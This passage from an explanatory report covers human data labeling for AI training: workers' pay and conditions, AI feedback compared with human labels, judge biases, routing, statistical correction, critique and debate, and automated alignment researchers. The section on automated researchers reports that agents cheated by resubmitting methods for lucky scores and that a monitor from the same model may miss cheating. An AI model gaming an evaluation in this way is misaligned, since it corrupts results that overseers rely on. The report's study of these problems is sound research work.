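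Highly qualified workers have similar complaints. A communications expert told bianet, a Turkish news site, that her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and refused to pay for tasks that ran over. The project also tripled its workforce, so tasks were gone within seconds of appearing. She went from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* also found that platforms reduced pay for overtime, based on interviews with over 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors.

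These accounts come mostly from people willing to talk to reporters or a union, so we can't tell from them how common each problem is. Other workers like the flexible hours. Dagens PS reports that one doctor told a magazine Mercor paid him as much per hour as his medical job did.

The conditions also matter to developers because they affect the data. In the CWA survey, more than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated time felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

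Suppose a vendor allows 300 seconds for a pair that takes 455 seconds to label properly. The budget for labeling 10,000 pairs then falls from $59,000 to $39,000. But a labeler who keeps to the limit has to skim, and may miss a wrong dose in a friendly answer. If she takes the full 455 seconds, her pay drops from $31 to about $20 an hour. The developer sees a saving in either case and may not discover any bad labels until after training.

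Some of the work is also distressing, since labelers may have to read about violence or suicide. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published by Dawn, describes people who annotate material so that a model can learn to write autopsy reports. Only 23% of the workers in the CWA survey had health insurance from their employer. bianet reports that research led by Utrecht University also links unpredictable work to anxiety and burnout, though mainly among people doing simple, low-paid tasks.

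Courts may shift some of these costs back to vendors. Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses in California, while denying that they broke the law. The judge had not given final approval by November 17, 2026, according to Infobae. The settlement is less than 2% of Scale's 2024 revenue, so it won't raise prices much. A ruling that labelers are employees could raise them more, because vendors might then have to pay for waiting time and benefits. A lawsuit in Texas accuses Mercor of wrongly treating its experts as independent contractors.

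### What laboratories don't publish

Dias reports that AI companies don't usually disclose which vendors they use. Researchers at SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit, had to piece together the supply network and found at least 30 data-work platforms serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Workers often sign agreements not to discuss their projects, and many never learn who the customer is.

The leading laboratories also don't routinely publish how much they spend on human data, how long each item takes, how many people label it, or how much they discard. Lambert says that even the balance between human judgments and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. Outsiders therefore have to estimate spending from vendors' revenue, and these estimates have the same problems as the comparison with spending on computing. Zhu and Kang recommend that organizations that track spending on computing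 start tracking human data too.

Before signing a $500,000 contract, a developer can run a cheap pilot to estimate the most important unknowns, which are how long the work takes and how much of it is usable. Labeling 200 pairs at 455 seconds each takes about 25 hours and costs around $1,200 with ordinary labelers or $4,200 with experts.

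## Which of this work can models take over, and what must people still supply?

A comparison that costs more than a dollar from a labeler can cost a cent or two from a model. Many developers therefore use AI feedback, in which a model supplies the judgments, comments or corrections that a labeler would otherwise write. Lambert says AI feedback began with preference comparisons, then spread to testing models and marking answers against rubrics. The saving is worthwhile only if the model's labels are good enough, and a developer who stops paying people for labels may be unable to check whether they are.

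### Does AI feedback train a worse model?

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had Google's PaLM 2 compare them too. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on PaLM 2's, then used each to train a smaller version of PaLM 2. People judged the results:

| Test | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
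|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues estimated from 2023 list prices that a label cost 6 cents from a model and 67 cents from a person.

The equal results are surprising because the reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately. It was right 74.2% of the time on summaries and 67.8% on helpful replies, compared with 79.3% and 76.0% for the one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues note that the human labels used in training and testing came from the same source. Some of the human-trained reward model's advantage may therefore have come from learning those labelers' habits, which wouldn't help it train a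 better model.

Label quality still mattered. When Lee and colleagues improved their instructions to PaLM 2, it agreed with people about which summary was better 78.0% of the time, up from 76.1%. People preferred summaries from a model trained on the improved labels over those from a model trained on labels from the simpler instructions 59% of the time.

### What the same money buys

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of labels, but a developer on a budget can buy far more labels from a model. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared equal spending instead in *Human or Synthetic?*. They priced a human comparison at $1.30, based on the cost of Anthropic's red-teaming data. A synthetic comparison cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. For helpfulness, $400 therefore bought about 300 human comparisons or 39,000 synthetic ones.

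An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic prompts and two answers to each. A larger model then compared each pair of answers 32 times in varying order, and the majority vote became the label. The researchers trained three small models on each kind of data, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with Direct Preference Optimization.

Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then stopped helping. Human data did little until the researchers had spent $13,000 on 10,000 comparisons, when it beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models. Human data never matched synthetic data on summaries. Llama 3.1 8B's summaries beat the reference summaries 59% of the time after training on human data and 72% after training on synthetic data. A small amount of human data could also do harm. Training on $300 worth cut Qwen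 2.5 7B's win rate on summaries from 41% to 20%, and it took about 6,000 comparisons to recover.

This is good evidence that synthetic data is the better buy for a small budget, but it doesn't show that a model's judgments are better than a person's. The synthetic and human-labeled data differed in their answers as well as their labels. The human-labeled summaries came from a dataset published in 2020, so a model that imitated them learned from much older writing. Another model also judged the results, although it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

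Adding human data also kept improving results after adding synthetic data had stopped helping. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the synthetic data stopped helping because one small model wrote all of it and one judge labeled it. A stronger model and judge, or human labels, might extend the gains.

There are fewer comparisons like these for other kinds of data. With rubrics and step labels, models did nearly as well as people on ordinary cases but much worse than people on hard ones. The translation errors that Gemini 1.5 Pro marked overlapped little with those that people marked.

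### When the judge and the writer make the same mistake

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a paper on combining human and model labels, tested GPT-5.2 on about 55,000 comparisons of chatbots' answers and found that it made the same choice as people 68% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so much of the disagreement between GPT-5.2 and people may come from differences between people.

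Predicting what a particular person wants is harder. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model that saw some of a buyer's choices predicted the rest correctly 61.6% of the time, which the paper describes as too low to replace human evaluation.

Some of a model judge's errors are easy to find and correct. Lee and colleagues asked PaLM 2 to compare each pair of summaries twice, reversing their order the second time. The smallest version picked the same position both times in 56% of cases, so its choice often depended more on the order than on the summaries. The largest version did so in 18%. To reduce this bias, the researchers averaged the results from both orders.

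Judges can also favor long answers, and answers that they or closely related models wrote. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. To guard against both biases, they used Anthropic's Claude as the judge and told it to prefer concise answers.

A model judge has more trouble catching errors when it lacks the same knowledge as the model it is judging. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose in 10 of every 100 answers about painkillers. A judge that catches 80% of these errors lets only two through. But if the judge learned the same wrong dose limits from the same web pages, it approves all ten, and training then rewards the model for repeating them. The judge might also mark down correct answers that contradict those limits. A judge from another company helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

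### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Simply mixing human and AI data doesn't seem to help. Lee and colleagues found no gain from adding PaLM 2's labels to human ones. When Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between human and synthetic data, the results were nearly always worse than those from the better source alone. But neither team chose which pairs people should label.

Routing means sending people the items on which their labels are likely to help most. In Xu and colleagues' method, GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then calculate how strongly the reward model supports each label it learned from:

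Δ = r(answer GPT-4o chose) − r(answer GPT-4o rejected)

The researchers keep a label if Δ is large, because the label then fits the pattern in the rest of the data. If Δ is small or negative, the label may be wrong. For example, GPT-4o might choose the friendly Answer A, even though it chose the answer with the right dose in most similar pairs. The reward model would then score Answer B higher, and Δ would be negative.

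The method reverses the labels with the most negative Δ automatically and sends the next most doubtful ones to people. It then trains a new reward model, counting each human label four times and leaving out many of the uncertain AI labels, and repeats the process. In a test that started from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of human labels raised accuracy on one dataset from 75.0% to 87.7% with this weighting, but only to 75.8% without it.

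With GPT-4o, people labeled only 6% of the pairs in that dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, a gain about 16 times that from human labels on randomly chosen pairs. At $1.30 each, labeling 6% of the 161,000 pairs would cost about $12,600, instead of $209,000 for all of them. Claude also preferred answers from a model trained on the routed data slightly more often than answers from a model trained on all the human labels.

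These results are probably close to a best case, because nobody collected new labels. The "human" labels came from the existing dataset, and the researchers had reversed 25% of them where a reward model trained on the full set disagreed. They did this to remove labelers' mistakes, and it improved the models they trained. But it may also have removed some sincere disagreements, and it made the labels easier for a reward model to predict than the unedited labels a real project would have to use.

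Routing can also miss errors that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers a friendly answer with the wrong dose, the reward model learns the same preference, Δ is large, and the pair never reaches a pharmacist. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the most trusted labels, but fewer than one in 1,000, or at most about 160 of the 161,000 pairs. If 1% of the trusted labels were wrong, a check of that size would probably find only one or two errors.

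### Correcting an average with a few human labels

If a developer only wants to measure how often a model behaves badly, prediction-powered inference can correct even the errors that a judge makes consistently. Suppose a model judge reads 100,000 medical answers and flags 8% as unsafe. Pharmacists then read a random 400 of them and consider 10% unsafe, but the judge flagged only 7% of the same 400. The judge's figure is 3 points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 8% + 3% = 11%. In general,

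estimate = average model label on all items + average of (human label − model label) on the checked items

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. The checked items have to be a random sample, so the doubtful cases that routing selects don't qualify.

The number of human labels required depends on how much the human-minus-model difference varies. Suppose people would answer yes to half of a set of yes-or-no questions. The standard deviation of their labels, a measure of spread, is then 0.5. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, the developer needs only

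(0.3 / 0.5)² = 0.36

or 36% as many human labels for the same precision. For example, 360 labels would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, where 1,000 would otherwise be necessary. This assumes that model labels are plentiful enough to add almost no error of their own.

But the judge has to be quite good. A spread of 0.3 means that the judge disagrees with people on 9% of the questions, if its mistakes go equally in both directions. If it disagreed on 32%, as GPT-5.2 did with people's choices between chatbots, the spread would be 0.57, and the correction would be noisier than the human labels alone.

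*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) describes a version that avoids this problem by giving a weak judge less weight. With the best weight, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between human and model labels. In the yes-or-no example, a judge that agrees with people 91% of the time has a correlation of 0.82 and saves about 67% of the labels. At 68% agreement, the correlation is 0.36 and the saving is 13%.

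The method also treats human labels as the truth, so it can't correct the pharmacists' mistakes. It doesn't help much with very rare failures either, because a small random check will usually miss them.

Prediction-powered inference measures a model's behavior but doesn't train the model. In the example, the developer learns that the judge misses about 3 unsafe answers per 100, but not which ones. A reward model trained on the judge's labels would still learn those mistakes. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) addresses training, and treats the human and AI labels as coming from labelers with different preferences. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a way to use earlier results to decide which models people should compare next, while keeping the final ranking statistically valid.

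### Helping people judge what they can't judge alone

Routing and prediction-powered inference both depend on people being able to judge the items they receive. A pharmacist can check a dose, but a labeler may be unable to find a subtle bug in a long program, even with plenty of time.

A model can help people evaluate answers by pointing out possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), labelers looked for flaws in answers with or without critiques from a model. The critiques helped them find more flaws at every level of severity in about the same time, although the biggest increase was in minor flaws.

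When labelers had the model's critiques to help them, most of the flaws they reported came from those critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The critiques may have been good, or the labelers may have accepted them too readily. The model had also learned from critiques written by the same pool of labelers, so it may have missed some of the same flaws they did.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code so that researchers would know which faults a critique should find. The contractors then ranked critiques of the code and recorded whether each one was comprehensive, invented a bug or complained about trivial points. The model critics found more bugs than human reviewers but also invented more. People working with a critic invented fewer than the critic did alone.

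False alarms can use up much of the time that a critic saves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs contain a serious bug, and a critic flags 90% of those and 20% of the other 950. It flags 45 programs with a serious bug and 190 without one. A labeler who checks every flag spends most of her time on sound programs, and may start to dismiss the warnings or trust them without checking.

In debate, two models could defend different answers to a question and criticize each other's arguments, while a person decides who is right. Proponents hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. In 2019, Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate's success depends on how well people judge it, which researchers can learn only by running experiments on people. They suggested starting with human debaters, for example by having experts argue in front of judges who don't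 know the subject.

Researchers can test any such method by having non-experts do a task with a model's help, then comparing their answers with those of experts who didn't help them. In 2022, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who discussed difficult questions with an unreliable chatbot answered them better than they or the chatbot did alone.

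Debate has also done well in a test of this kind. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that people who had not read a story answered 88% of questions about it correctly after a debate between models that had read it, compared with 60% without the debate. But the debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judges knew were genuine. The judges lacked only the story and could follow an argument about it. Someone judging a debate about a drug interaction might not understand the evidence even if she could see all of it.

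### Automated researchers

Models can also take over deciding how to train a safer model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 in an August study from Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and revealing private information.

For each failure, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time. They could see one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours. The researchers measured progress on each test as

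share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

where a perfect score is 1. Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap. The agents had to improve all three to five tests for a failure, because the overall score was a geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. About three-quarters of the methods trained the model on text it had written itself. The rules prohibited copying answers from a stronger model.

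The comparison with people is less clear. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. But the average human proposal is a weak standard, and Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150.

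The agents provided many tested methods for about the same money as one untested idea from the researcher. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing for all the training runs. A researcher cost $150 an hour, so eight hours of work would cost $1,200.

The agents still depended heavily on people. Researchers chose the failures, selected and validated the tests, set the rules and decided which other abilities the model had to keep. The agents also built on published human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a version of one published technique, and removing the literature review reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7% in a single trial. Agents that started from a researcher's new idea did no better or worse than the others, but both groups had read the same papers.

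Someone also has to check the agents' work. In the study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed forms of cheating that this model is bad at recognizing.

In a final experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap with around 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this approach roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the experiment measured only the ten chosen failures, while a production procedure has to deal with many others.

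### Goals and samples, or an independent check?

One view is that people will mainly need to state goals and check samples of the results. Chen and colleagues propose something similar, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that work, and people refine the best methods. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent, which reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias "with minimal human intervention".

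The opposing view is that replacing people with models removes the independent check that would show whether the replacement worked. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), cited by Chen and colleagues, argue that automated research can be dangerous where human judgment is flawed, because an agent's errors may go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to such research. They first published their study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and later gave it a title that makes a narrower claim.

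The first view is better supported for failures that people can recognize and test. People can check the model independently by judging a random sample of answers before they see its verdicts. The sample can be fairly small unless the failures are rare.

But much of that evidence depends on checks by people. Lee and colleagues had people judge the final models, which is how they knew that AI labels worked. Xu and colleagues could measure the benefit of routing because they had a complete set of human labels. If developers stop collecting such labels, they can still use old ones to test new judges, but those labels won't cover failures that appear only in newer models. Chen and colleagues similarly acknowledge that an agent can't improve a score on a failure nobody has written a test for.

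Checking samples is also much weaker for work that people can't judge unaided. A labeler who relies on a model's critique to find a bug may repeat the model's mistake, and reading more samples won't correct it. People therefore need to supply cases whose answers were established another way, such as programs with planted bugs or questions that specialists have already settled. They must also keep those answers out of the training data, since a model that has memorized them would pass the test without being able to do the work.
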